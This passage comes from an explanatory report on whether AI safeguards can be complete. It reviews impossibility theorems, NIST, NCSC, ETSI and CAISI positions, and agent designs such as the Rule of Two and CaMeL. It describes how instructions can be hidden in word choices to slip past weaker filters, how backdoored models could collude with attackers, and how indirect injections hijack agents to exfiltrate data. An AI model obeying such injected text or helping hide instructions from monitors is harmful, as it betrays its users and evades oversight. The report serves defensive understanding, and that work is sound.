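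In practice, a gatekeeper does not have to classify every program correctly. It can refuse the Goldbach program with little harm, since hardly anyone needs to run it. Pérez-Acle therefore asks whether the gatekeeper can have a checkable list of programs that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. Such a list can exist even when a complete classification is impossible.

In simulations with 2.2 million random programs and some adversarial ones, Pérez-Acle found that the difficult cases were deliberately designed and not typical of programs in general. An attacker will design such programs, so their rarity among random programs offers little protection by itself. But a gatekeeper stays safe against them if it refuses to run any program it cannot certify.

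These theorems do not apply to ordinary requests. A program's code and input determine what it does, whereas the harm from an answer about bank encryption depends on the person who reads it. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper has the rules, all the code and unlimited time, so only the limits of computation can make it fail. A filter for ordinary requests lacks information about the reader, which no amount of computation can supply. Franco and Gershenson also leave the meaning of "dangerous" open, because they consider it partly subjective.

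### Instructions locked in a puzzle

Providers often protect a model with a filter that uses much less compute than the model itself. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that such a filter cannot protect every model. They require the filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, which rules out a filter that refuses everything.

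Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of sending a message that nobody can read until they have done a certain amount of computation. In the best-known version, the solver starts with the number 2, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a large number N, and repeats this t times. The result,

2^(2ᵗ) mod N,

is the key to the message. As far as anyone knows, a solver cannot skip steps or divide them among many computers, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The sender has a shortcut, because she made N by multiplying two primes that only she knows. If t is a billion, the solver needs a billion squarings, while the sender needs a few thousand.

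An attacker can use such a puzzle to hide a harmful instruction, but must also hide the puzzle, because a filter would notice a block of random-looking digits in the middle of a prompt. A long text might have several thousand places where either of two words would do, such as "big" or "large". An innocent writer chooses between them at random, whereas the attacker follows the binary digits of the puzzle. Those digits look random to anyone without the time to solve the puzzle, so the attacker's text looks like an innocent one. Ball and colleagues do this with the random choices that a language model makes as it writes. The method works only if innocent prompts vary a lot, since the puzzle has to fit within that variation.

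In the proof, the model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the attacker's prompts from innocent ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers have not proved this, but assumptions of this kind are standard in their field, and much of everyday security depends on them.

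A bigger limitation is that the theorem proves only that some model of this kind exists. Ball and colleagues call its behaviour contrived. Ordinary language models do not search a user's choice of synonyms for hidden puzzles. An attacker could ask a model to do so, but a filter could read that request.

They reply that cryptographers have often seen artificial weaknesses turn into real ones. In 2016 a thief used a flaw that had seemed contrived to steal over $60 million through programs on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. This is a good reason to take the construction seriously, but one case cannot show how often artificial weaknesses lead to practical attacks.

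The gap in computing power has a practical counterpart in filters that cannot decode what the AI model can read. Ball's theorem formalizes Wei and colleagues' argument for safety-capability parity, for a theoretical setting where the gap is as damaging as it can be.

A provider could close the gap by using a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the provider could then use the filter instead of the model, and would also have to make the filter trustworthy. This objection is weaker when only a small share of traffic needs the check that takes more computation, as in the later version of Anthropic's classifiers. Those classifiers also use the model's internal vectors, whereas the theorem covers only filters without access to a model's internals while it runs.

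Two further theorems apply even to filters that are much slower than the model. In one, the model shares a secret key with the attacker. In the other, the model has a public key that anyone can use to send it encrypted messages. Both theorems need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but they require a model that cooperates with the attacker. They might therefore apply to a model in which someone has planted a back door, but not to a normal model that a user has tricked.

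Filtering the answers can also fail, even though any harmful content has to appear in them. Ball and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But they construct the standard of harm along with the model, so the theorem does not show that any particular kind of harm is difficult to recognise. They acknowledge that a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to see in the text. Their example of a harder case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding clients with certain characteristics.

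The proof also covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. Some methods of watermarking a model's text are meant to survive editing, and in the proof an attacker hides a harmful instruction in the same way. If the watermark survives the filter's changes, so does the instruction.

### Rewriting risky prompts

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, give a different argument about rewriting, which uses geometry and no cryptography. They consider a wrapper, a program that receives each prompt and passes a possibly altered version to the model. Every prompt x has a risk score f(x), and the wrapper D turns x into D(x). They prove that D cannot have all of these properties:

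- It is continuous, so similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility, so D(x) = x whenever f(x) is below the limit τ.
- It is complete, so f(D(x)) is below τ for every prompt.

The theorem assumes that the risk score is also continuous, that some prompts score above the limit and some below, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it does not fall into separate pieces.

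A simple case shows why the theorem is true. Let prompts be the points on a line from 0 to 1, with risk x at point x and a limit of 0.5. The wrapper must leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. These points approach 0.5, so a continuous wrapper must leave 0.5 unchanged too. But the risk there is 0.5, which is not below the limit, so the wrapper is not complete.

This failure may be harmless, however. Suppose that the wrapper changes x to 1 − x whenever x is above 0.5:

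| Risk of the original prompt | Risk after rewriting |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 |

The wrapper is continuous, leaves every safe prompt alone and makes every prompt above the limit safe. It fails only at 0.5, where the risk equals the limit. If "complete" meant that the risk must not exceed 0.5, this wrapper would be complete.

Bhatt and colleagues then prove a stronger result under an extra condition. Let z be a prompt exactly at the limit that the wrapper leaves unchanged, and let x be a prompt at distance d from z. They assume a number K that limits how far apart the wrapper can move two prompts, so D(x) is at most Kd from z. The wrapper has therefore moved x by at most (K + 1)d. If it lowers risk by at most ℓ for each unit of distance that it moves a prompt, it can lower the risk of x by at most

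ℓ(K + 1)d.

If x exceeds the limit by more than this, it remains unsafe after rewriting, and so do all prompts close enough to it.

For example, suppose risk rises by 10 per unit of distance in one direction from z, with ℓ = 1 and K = 2. At a distance of 0.1, the risk is 1 above the limit, but the wrapper can lower it by at most 0.3. The rewritten prompt is still at least 0.7 above the limit.

In effect, the extra condition requires risk to rise faster than the wrapper can reduce it. It fails on the line from 0 to 1. There ℓ and K are both 1, so the wrapper can lower risk by up to 2d, while the risk of a prompt exceeds the limit by only d. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that any prompt stays above the limit. Bhatt and colleagues tested three models and report that the condition held in the two that had prompts above the limit.

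They also give a minimum size for the region of prompts close to the limit. In a space of n dimensions, it is at least

Vₙ · (ε / 4L)ⁿ

where Vₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1, ε is the width of the band of risk scores just below the limit, and L limits how fast risk can change. If ε/4L is 0.1, the guaranteed volume is 0.2 in one dimension but only about 0.00000000026 in ten, and language models use thousands. It also measures a region in an abstract space, which may contain very few of the prompts that people actually write.

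Real prompts probably don't form a continuous space, because a prompt is a sequence of separate tokens, and no text lies halfway between "big" and "large". Bhatt and colleagues connect the observed prompts with a continuous surface and show that their theorems hold on any such surface, but the point where a wrapper fails may not correspond to any text.

Continuity is not obviously desirable either. Asking how to kill a frozen program differs by only a few letters from asking how to kill a person, and a good safeguard should treat the two very differently. A filter that blocks every prompt above a threshold changes its response this abruptly. The paper's introduction gives input classifiers as an example of the defences it covers, but its list of exclusions includes discrete classifiers, blocklists and any system that can reject a prompt. It also excludes safety training, output filters and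 human review. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most safeguards in use.

A separate result for finite sets of prompts does not assume continuity. If a wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged and makes every unsafe one safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. With seven safe prompts and three unsafe ones, ten inputs must share seven outputs. This loses information, but the wrapper is meant to remove the content of unsafe prompts.

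Bhatt and colleagues checked all their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. This makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely, but Lean can't check whether the assumptions are true of language models.

### Telling trusted text from untrusted text

The theorems on prompt injection concern the source problem. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) consider a system that puts trusted and untrusted text into one stream of tokens and decides which to obey from the content alone. According to their theorem, any learned method of making this decision is forgeable, meaning that an attacker can write something that makes the model treat untrusted text as a trusted instruction "with non-zero probability".

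Bhattarai and Vu support the theorem with a short proof sketch. A rule based on content depends on how text looks. The attacker chooses how the untrusted text looks, so he can imitate whatever features the rule relies on. Their general claim that training alone cannot guarantee separation follows a 2023 paper by Wolf and colleagues.

The sketch is convincing for systems in which the attacker can write anything the developer can. But where the provider reserves special tokens for role tags, the trusted text contains tokens the attacker cannot copy, so the attacker has to get the model to disregard them. The experiments on role confusion show that this often works. Experiments are needed to show this because it does not follow from the fact that trusted and untrusted text share a stream.

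The phrase "non-zero probability" also makes the theorem weaker than it sounds, because a probability of one in a trillion trillion would count. A language model gives every possible next token some probability, however small, so almost any input has a non-zero chance of producing almost any output unless software rules some tokens out.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint of June 2026, gives a formula for the error. Suppose that someone sees one of the model's internal vectors and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The best strategy is to choose the source that produces this vector more often. Its error rate is

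Pₑ = (1 − TV) / 2

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same event. If TV is 0, the sources look identical and the guess is wrong half the time. If TV is 1, they never produce the same vector and the guess is always right. At TV = 0.98, the error is 0.02/2, or 1%.

This textbook formula also applies to the intent problem. If honest users and fraudsters send the same question about phishing equally often, TV is 0 and a filter can do no better than a coin toss.

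The preprint concludes from the formula that provenance cannot be recovered perfectly unless the two distributions are completely separate. The overlap is easy to establish for the vectors that enter the model, because each token has the same vector whoever wrote it. Across three tokenisers, 61.5% to 82.3% of the tokens found in system prompts also appeared in users' messages. But a model does not have to identify a text's source from a single word such as "the". By the later layers, it has also taken in the role tags and the surrounding text.

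For these later vectors, the preprint simply assumes that the distributions overlap. By the formula, that is the same as assuming that the best guess is sometimes wrong, which is the conclusion. The theorem adds only a way to convert the amount of overlap into an error rate.

The preprint offers measurements from Llama 3.1 8B to support this assumption. Using 300 texts from each source, it measured a distance between the two groups of 0.61 at the start of the model, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at the last layer measured. These figures do not establish the assumption, because this distance is not TV and can fall short of its maximum even when two distributions do not overlap. Other evidence suggests that ordinary models do confuse sources. For example, role probes still classified tool-tagged user messages as the user's. However, that evidence comes from particular models, and a different model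 might separate the sources completely.

The formula gives the average error for ordinary text, but an attacker can search for text that falls in the overlap, so an error rate of 1% would not mean that 1% of attacks succeed. The preprint gives a second bound for this case and predicts that the error will approach 50% as the attacker's budget grows, but it does not prove this. Even a model that correctly identifies the source of an instruction may still obey it, as the findings of Dong and colleagues suggest.

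The preprint's main theorem concerns a property called Semantic-Faithful Control. A model has this property if its decisions to refuse, use a tool or store something depend only on what the untrusted text means, not on its encoding. The same request should lead to the same decision whether it is written in plain English, encoded in Base64 or followed by a meaningless string.

The proof starts from the fact that a request has an unlimited number of possible encodings, while training covers only finitely many. Good behaviour on the encodings in the training data therefore does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest. The proof's conclusion, that the model actually fails on some encoding, does not follow from this. A child who has practised a few hundred additions may have learned to add any two numbers, even though a finite test cannot prove that she has.

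The property is also stricter than security requires. It requires exactly the same probabilities for every encoding, so a model that refuses a request 99.99% of the time in English and 99.98% of the time in Base64 does not have it. A model that answers a harmless question in English but refuses all encoded text also lacks the property, even though an attacker gains nothing from the refusal.

In the preprint's own behavioural test, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both refused all five kinds of prompt injection. The injected text changed only the length, framing and wording of the refusals. By the preprint's own account, these changes do not violate the property in its strict sense.

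The theorem does not apply to designs that enforce the separation outside the learned part of the model, but such designs can still be vulnerable. The preprint cites ASIDE as an early example of such a design, and ASIDE models still followed a substantial share of injected instructions in tests.

### How rare or costly an attack must be

An imperfect safeguard can still be good enough, and these theorems don't establish how often attacks on a real product must succeed or how much effort they must take. Bhattarai and Vu's theorem holds whether a forged instruction works half the time or once in a billion attempts. An attacker would soon succeed at the first rate but would need about 690 million independent attempts for an even chance at the second. Pérez-Acle states that his results give no probability of harm and do not show that deployed agents fail.

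The work of Ball and colleagues is a partial exception, because it does cover how much computing an attack takes. For the model in their proof, writing an attack prompt takes hardly more computing than writing an innocent one. But that model was built to be vulnerable, and the result provides no estimate for any other model.

Measured security can improve a great deal without contradicting any of the theorems. For example, the UK AI Security Institute needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak in the newer of two models, but it still found one. Vassilev told NIST that the goal is to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can spend. The theorems neither rule that out nor show that it is achievable.

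The acceptable failure rate depends on what a successful attack can do. Suppose an injection succeeds 0.1% of the time. That may be good enough for an assistant that only drafts replies for its user to read. But an agent that can make bank transfers and receives a thousand independent injections will probably follow at least one. If a single successful attack would be disastrous, the developer needs a guarantee. Finite training and testing cannot provide one, so it would have to come from limits on the agent that hold even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

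## What do NIST and other official bodies say?

NIST has addressed the limits of AI safeguards in a January 2024 news release, its March 2025 attack taxonomy, and the June 2026 announcement of Vassilev's proof. Of these, only the taxonomy is agency guidance. Security agencies and standards organisations elsewhere have also taken positions, which differ in their claims and in how far each organisation has committed itself.

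### From "as yet" to "never"

In the 2024 release introducing the first edition of the taxonomy, NIST wrote that there was no foolproof way "as yet" to protect AI from misdirection, and that developers and users should be wary of anyone who claimed otherwise. Vassilev said that people who claim to have solved the theoretical problems "are selling snake oil", but he also encouraged researchers to come up with better defences.

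This statement covers all kinds of AI, and its main example is a driverless car that misreads road markings. NIST blamed the lack of a foolproof defence partly on training datasets that are too large for people to monitor and filter. The size of these datasets is a good reason to worry about corrupted training data, but it does not explain why a model follows an instruction hidden in a CV. The 2024 statement shows little more than that NIST's experts knew of no complete defence at the time.

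By June 2026, NIST had dropped the qualifier "as yet". It wrote that AI can never be completely unassailable "using conventional security models", and that there will always be a prompt that makes a system disregard its rules. The headline refers to a "NIST Mathematical Proof", but the text attributes the proof to Vassilev alone, who published it in a peer-reviewed journal. NIST publicised his finding without issuing a new guideline. The proof also does not establish NIST's claim, because the unprovable truths it identifies concern the length of programs.

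Vassilev is the scientist quoted in the 2024 release, the taxonomy's first author and the proof's only author, so the three publications do not independently confirm one another.

### The taxonomy's classes

NIST first published the taxonomy, which it describes as voluntary guidelines, in 2024 and finalised it in 2025. Its six authors came from NIST, the American and British government AI institutes, Northeastern University and Cisco. They based it on published research, conversations with experts and their own work, and outsiders commented on a draft.

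Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI mainly by what the attacker wants and what the attacker can control. They distinguish four main aims:

| Aim | What the attacker wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | To stop other people from using the system | A web page orders the model to do a long task before it answers |
| Integrity | To make the system work against its purpose | A document makes the model hide one of its sources |
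| Privacy | To obtain restricted information | An email makes the model forward other emails to the attacker |
| Misuse | To get around the owner's restrictions | A user gets instructions that the model should refuse to give |

An attacker who can send messages to the model has "query access", which is enough for a direct attack. An indirect injection requires "resource control", the ability to change something that the model will read. In the CV example, the candidate has resource control and may never use the assistant. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the person harmed by an indirect injection is often the system's main user.

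This classification handles the source problem well, because an investigator can usually establish who was able to write what. It avoids the intent problem by defining misuse as deliberately getting around the owner's restrictions. Under this definition, a bank's security engineer who rewords a question to get past a refusal is an attacker, even if she only wants to test her own bank's systems, while a fraudster who gets an answer to an innocent-looking question is not. Researchers can therefore study jailbreaks without knowing anyone's purpose, but whoever writes the restrictions still has to decide which requests to refuse.

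### What the taxonomy concedes about defences

Vassilev and colleagues call the design of defences "inherently ad hoc and fallible", because for many tasks no machine-learning algorithm has been proven secure. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system has a required property, could provide such proofs. Engineers use it in avionics and cryptography, where it is very expensive, but researchers have not yet extended it to models as large as today's.

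They also doubt much of the evidence for existing defences. Researchers should try hard to break the defences they propose, but this is difficult and slow, so new defences often look powerful until someone tries an unforeseen attack. Tests may also underestimate what an attacker with more time, money or luck could achieve. Their results can go out of date when the developer changes the model or someone invents a new attack.

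The taxonomy takes a position between those of the two news releases on whether a complete defence is possible. Vassilev and colleagues write that fully robust systems "may be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions". The "may" and the reference to assumptions make this claim more careful than the 2026 announcement. The taxonomy cites other researchers' results, including the finding that if a model has any chance of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour.

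The taxonomy advises designing systems on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it. For indirect injection, it says only that designers "may" work on this assumption. It deliberately leaves open how much risk an organisation should accept, since that depends on the use, so it does not tell a company whether its email agent is safe enough.

### The NCSC's "inherently confusable" deputy

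The NCSC's best-known argument on prompt injection appears in a December 2025 post on its official blog for security professionals. David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, signed the post and wrote it partly in the first person, so it has the weight of a senior official's published judgement but is not a formal standard.

He accepts that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, but he sees no way to make a similar repair inside a language model. He calls the model "inherently confusable" and concludes that developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of expecting a fix.

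His claims vary in strength. He writes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever totally mitigate prompt injection the way programmers can mitigate SQL injection, and later that there is "a good chance" of this. In between, he argues that the risk "can't be mitigated" at all. The hedged versions fit his evidence better, because he describes how current models work and proves nothing about future ones. He also recommends several techniques that make injection harder, such as marking outside text as data.

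David C suggests judging the possible impact by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the model's tools. If the recruiter's assistant can only enter scores, the worst outcome is false scores. If it can also open other candidates' files and send email, the worst outcome is that a candidate gains free access to the recruiter's files and mailbox. He writes that if an organisation could not tolerate the remaining risk, its use case may be a poor one for a language model. None of the other official statements described here raises the possibility of not using the technology as directly.

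David C fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. A decade of breaches then led to safer defaults, and the attacks are now rare in websites. Companies are now building generative AI into most applications in the same way. But the web industry had a reliable fix to adopt. If he is right, users of language models may suffer similar breaches and still have no equivalent fix.

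### A European standard

ETSI is one of three organisations that the European Union officially recognises as makers of European standards. In April 2025 it published TS 104 223, a technical specification for AI security that David C aligned his advice with. Its successor, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), followed in December. National standards bodies approved it, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*, and had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Its approval process was more formal than that of anything else described here, but companies have to comply only if a law or contract requires it.

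The ETSI standard has 13 principles, which cover a system's life from design to disposal. It mentions indirect prompt injection only in the introduction, as one of the risks that distinguish AI from traditional software. But it requires developers to design systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", and ETSI defines such attacks broadly enough to include injections and jailbreaks.

A later clause warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" whatever controls their owners apply. This is compatible with the requirement only if withstanding an attack includes limiting the damage when it succeeds. In the press release, ETSI (2026), the chair of the committee responsible, Scott Cadzow, was more optimistic, saying that the work "means that organisations can have full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design. The text that the national bodies approved makes a weaker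 claim and is the better guide to ETSI's position.

Developers must tell the organisations that run the system about any threat they identify but cannot resolve, and those organisations must then tell its users. This requirement suits prompt injection particularly well. A company that offers the recruiter an assistant would have to explain that the assistant may obey instructions in a CV. The company should also explain the possible effects and what she can do about them.

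In this standard, ETSI cites a 2023 guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), *AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell*, to support its principles on secure design, human oversight, protecting assets and monitoring. It also cites guidelines from the NCSC and an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy. These bodies therefore agree partly because they read one another's work.

### OWASP's ranking

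OWASP is an open community of security specialists. It has no official powers, but officials such as David C cite its work. It ranks prompt injection first among the risks to language-model applications. The ranking does not imply that the problem is insoluble, because a flaw with a known fix can also be a leading risk if developers fail to apply the fix, as happened with SQL injection.

Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for the security vendor Pillar Security, made a stronger statement at a conference, calling prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem. Infosecurity Magazine reported his remarks in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026). As with the "NIST Mathematical Proof", the headline attaches an organisation's name to one person's view.

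### CAISI's tests of agents

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has mostly contributed measurements. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests on an agent that ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI uses "agent hijacking" to mean an indirect injection that makes an agent take harmful actions.

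In AgentDojo's simulated office, the strongest existing attack succeeded against the model 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others, where the best succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments, which they weren't designed for. The model is now two years old, so these figures are weak evidence about current agents. They do show that a model can resist known attacks much better than its predecessor and still be easy to hijack with new ones.

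CAISI also recommends reporting results separately for each harmful action. In one set of five actions, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, attacks succeeded on average 57% of the time with one attempt and 80% within 25 attempts. Some actions were much easier to cause than others, so a low average could hide a high success rate on the most damaging one.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* discusses the contest reported by Dziemian's group, which CAISI had helped plan how to analyse, and concludes that comparing models in this way can help people choose one. It also mentions CAISI's own evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which were easier to trick than leading American ones into running malware or sending out users' login details.

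CAISI calls hijacking "a persistent challenge" but does not claim that a solution is impossible. In January 2026 it issued a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), asking the public, among other things, which controls work, how mature they are, and whether any ordinary cybersecurity practices are unsuitable for agents. CAISI notes that some organisations already apply "least privilege", which means giving each program only the access it needs. The notice sets no rules, and NIST was evidently still gathering evidence on how to secure agents more than three years after Willison had named prompt injection.

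### "No defence yet" and "no defence possible"

The 2024 release and CAISI's reports describe the defences that existed when they were written. A new defence that survived years of determined attack would make them out of date but wouldn't show that they had been wrong. The 2026 announcement makes a claim about every possible defence, which only a valid proof could establish. David C's argument falls in between, because it rests on the design of current models and might not apply to a different design.

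The difference hardly matters to a company choosing an agent today, because on either view it cannot get complete protection. It matters more for plans that depend on future models. A company that believes "not yet" might give an agent access to its bank account now and expect a later model to remove the danger. If David C is right, that model may never exist, and the company needs limits that work without it.

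The statements also concern different problems. David C and CAISI both write about the source problem, and CAISI's request for information excludes chatbots that cannot act and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. The 2026 announcement is mainly about jailbreaks, and so about the intent problem. The NCSC's position therefore does not confirm Vassilev's theorem, nor does the theorem prove that prompt injection is incurable. The taxonomy covers both problems, and ETSI's general requirement covers both without analysing either.

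### What they recommend

The recommendations overlap more than the claims do. A dash means that the source gives no specific advice on the point.

| Measure | NIST, 2026 announcement | Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 | David C | ETSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Constant search for new attacks | Continued testing after release | — | Before release and after major updates |
| Updating | Continuous | Repairs after a successful attack | — | Security updates where possible |
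| Limits on privilege | Limit the impact of an attack | Separate models with different permissions | The main safeguard | Only the permissions a system needs |
| Monitoring | In the headline, without detail | Log what users do | Log inputs, outputs and tool calls | Log what users and the system do |
| Recovery | Quick recovery | — | — | A recovery plan and a known good state to restore |

The 2026 announcement mainly emphasizes finding dangerous prompts before attackers do and updating the guardrails against them. David C is wary of a related approach, blocking text that contains known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. He prioritizes limiting what the system can do over trying to keep malicious text away from the model.

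Much of this disagreement arises because they address different problems. If an injected command tells an agent to send out a file, software can block the transfer even if the model follows the command. When a user jailbreaks a chatbot to get dangerous instructions, the answer itself is the harm, and the chatbot may not need any privileges to give it. The provider then depends much more on refusal training, filters and knowledge of the user.

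Monitoring also has limits. David C expects attackers to need several tries, so an organisation that watches for failed tool calls may notice an attack before it succeeds. But if the attacker has practised on his own copy of the product, the victim's logs will contain only the final attempt.

### Whether "never secure" becomes an excuse

Vassilev and colleagues argue that AI systems are worth testing despite theoretical limits, because testing can close off many kinds of attack and make the rest too difficult for most attackers. All software security involves managing risk that cannot be eliminated. Banks and hospitals run programs that certainly contain undiscovered flaws, and nobody accepts this as a reason to leave known flaws unfixed. This is the usual reply to the concern that, if no safeguard can be complete, a company might blame every breach on the technology and spend less on prevention.

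In the contest that CAISI helped to analyse, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the least resistant model as against the most resistant. A limit that applies to every model cannot explain this gap. The gap fits the UK AI Security Institute's view that companies' effort matters most.

The comparison with other software can also become an excuse for treating AI as no riskier than anything else a company runs. A model trained to resist one attack may still follow a reworded version, whereas a patch for an ordinary program usually closes the flaw it was written for. Vassilev told NIST that finding and using an unknown flaw in traditional software has often taken the resources of a state, but that there are effectively limitless ways to hide harmful intent in ordinary language. ETSI likewise warns of a "higher" level of risk.

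A more practical answer is to hold companies to duties they can meet even if nobody solves the problem. ETSI requires them to give an agent only the permissions it needs, keep logs, have a recovery plan, and tell users about threats the developer could not resolve. An auditor can check all of these, and ETSI has a companion specification for assessing compliance. But ETSI lets operators consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when they choose controls. This leaves room for weak effort, particularly where an attack would mostly hurt other people, such as the candidates whose files the recruiter's assistant can open.

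## What can be secured when the model itself can be fooled?

A simple rule for setting an agent's permissions is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privilege than that person. If the text takes control of the model, the text's author gains no extra privilege. For example, a job candidate cannot open other candidates' files or send email from the recruiter's account, so the recruiter's AI assistant should be unable to do either while it reads the candidate's CV. Ordinary software can enforce this by switching off those tools, which works however persuasive the CV is.

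Applied strictly, the rule would make the assistant useless, because a candidate cannot enter scores in the recruiter's system either. The developer has to allow one narrow exception, such as letting the assistant return a score from 1 to 10, and accept that a candidate may influence that score.

Many agents fall far short of this rule because they run under the user's own login. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. An assistant logged in as the recruiter can open every file she can, even though her request to score one CV justifies opening only that CV.

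### Three dangerous conditions and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent can access private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. The attacker puts an instruction in the content, and the agent follows it by fetching the data and sending it out. The theft fails if any one of these conditions is missing.

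Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such a flaw, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data left. Blocking every route is hard, because loading an image or showing the user a link can carry data out in the web address. No vendor can protect users who combine tools from different makers, such as one that reads email and another that opens private files.

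Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

A person or another reliable check should supervise any agent that needs all three. In Meta's examples, a travel assistant that reads the web and holds the user's private details must ask before it books or pays. A research agent that browses the web and fills in forms runs without the user's logins. A coding agent with access to production systems reads only text from known authors. An agent can also change configuration during a session, for instance by reading the web first, then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

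Some attacks need only two of Willison's conditions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker using a victim's email assistant to ask a coworker to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. The assistant has to read untrusted email and send messages, but it needs no private data. An injection could also make it delete an important email, which requires no outside communication.

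Meta's broader wording covers the deletion, because deleting an email changes state. It covers the message to the coworker only if the developer counts a mailbox that colleagues trust as a "sensitive system". A developer who asks only whether the agent can see secrets would wrongly conclude that this assistant satisfies the rule. Meta also acknowledges that an agent that follows the rule can still give its user false information.

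### Six design patterns

Many useful jobs need all three properties. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs for such jobs, all following the principle that untrusted text must be unable to trigger any harmful action once a model has read it. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each design restricts what the agent can do.

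| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results; a malicious request can still affect the choice |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
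| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a limited answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing outside text, and another reads it without tools | Falsify the values that the reading model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside text arrives | Falsify the values that the program uses |
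| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Affect the first step, before the deletion |

A fixed plan protects little if its tools are too general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that commits to only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

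Map-reduce is one of the patterns proposed for screening CVs. One model would read each CV and return a score, and ordinary software would rank the scores. An instruction hidden in one CV could then neither change another candidate's score nor send out the recruiter's files. But it could still raise the score of the candidate who wrote it, which is what that candidate wanted. The pattern limits the attack but can't prevent it, because a CV has to be able to affect its own score.

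### CaMeL, step by step

The best-known example of code-then-execute is CaMeL, published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him the sales report. The plan below is adapted from an example in Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

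```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's address", email)
report = get_file("Sales report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

A planning model writes this program from the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model finishes writing before any software opens the email, so nothing in the email can add a line to the program.

An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, then carries out the plan. It fetches the email and labels it with its source and who may read it. It then passes the email to a second model, which has no tools and must return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter stores the result under the name "address", labels it as coming from the email, and never shows it to the planning model.

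Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the labels. The policy might require that the user trusts the recipient and that the recipient is allowed to read the report. If both conditions hold, the interpreter sends the report. Otherwise it refuses or asks the user.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the reading model may follow it, but that model can only return an address, and the plan has no line that forwards a mailbox. The untrusted text only fills a placeholder, as user input does in a parameterised query.

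The reading model can still return the wrong address. In April 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models, but without the labels. The CaMeL paper points out that in that design an injection could replace Bob's address with the attacker's, and a correct plan would then send the report to the attacker. CaMeL's interpreter can stop this because the labels mark the address as coming from an untrusted email.

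However, the label records only where the address came from. Bob's real address, taken from the same email, would have the same label, so a policy based on the source alone must either block both addresses or allow both. A contact list helps if Bob is already on it, though it may also let through the wrong address if that address belongs to another contact.

### What the protection costs

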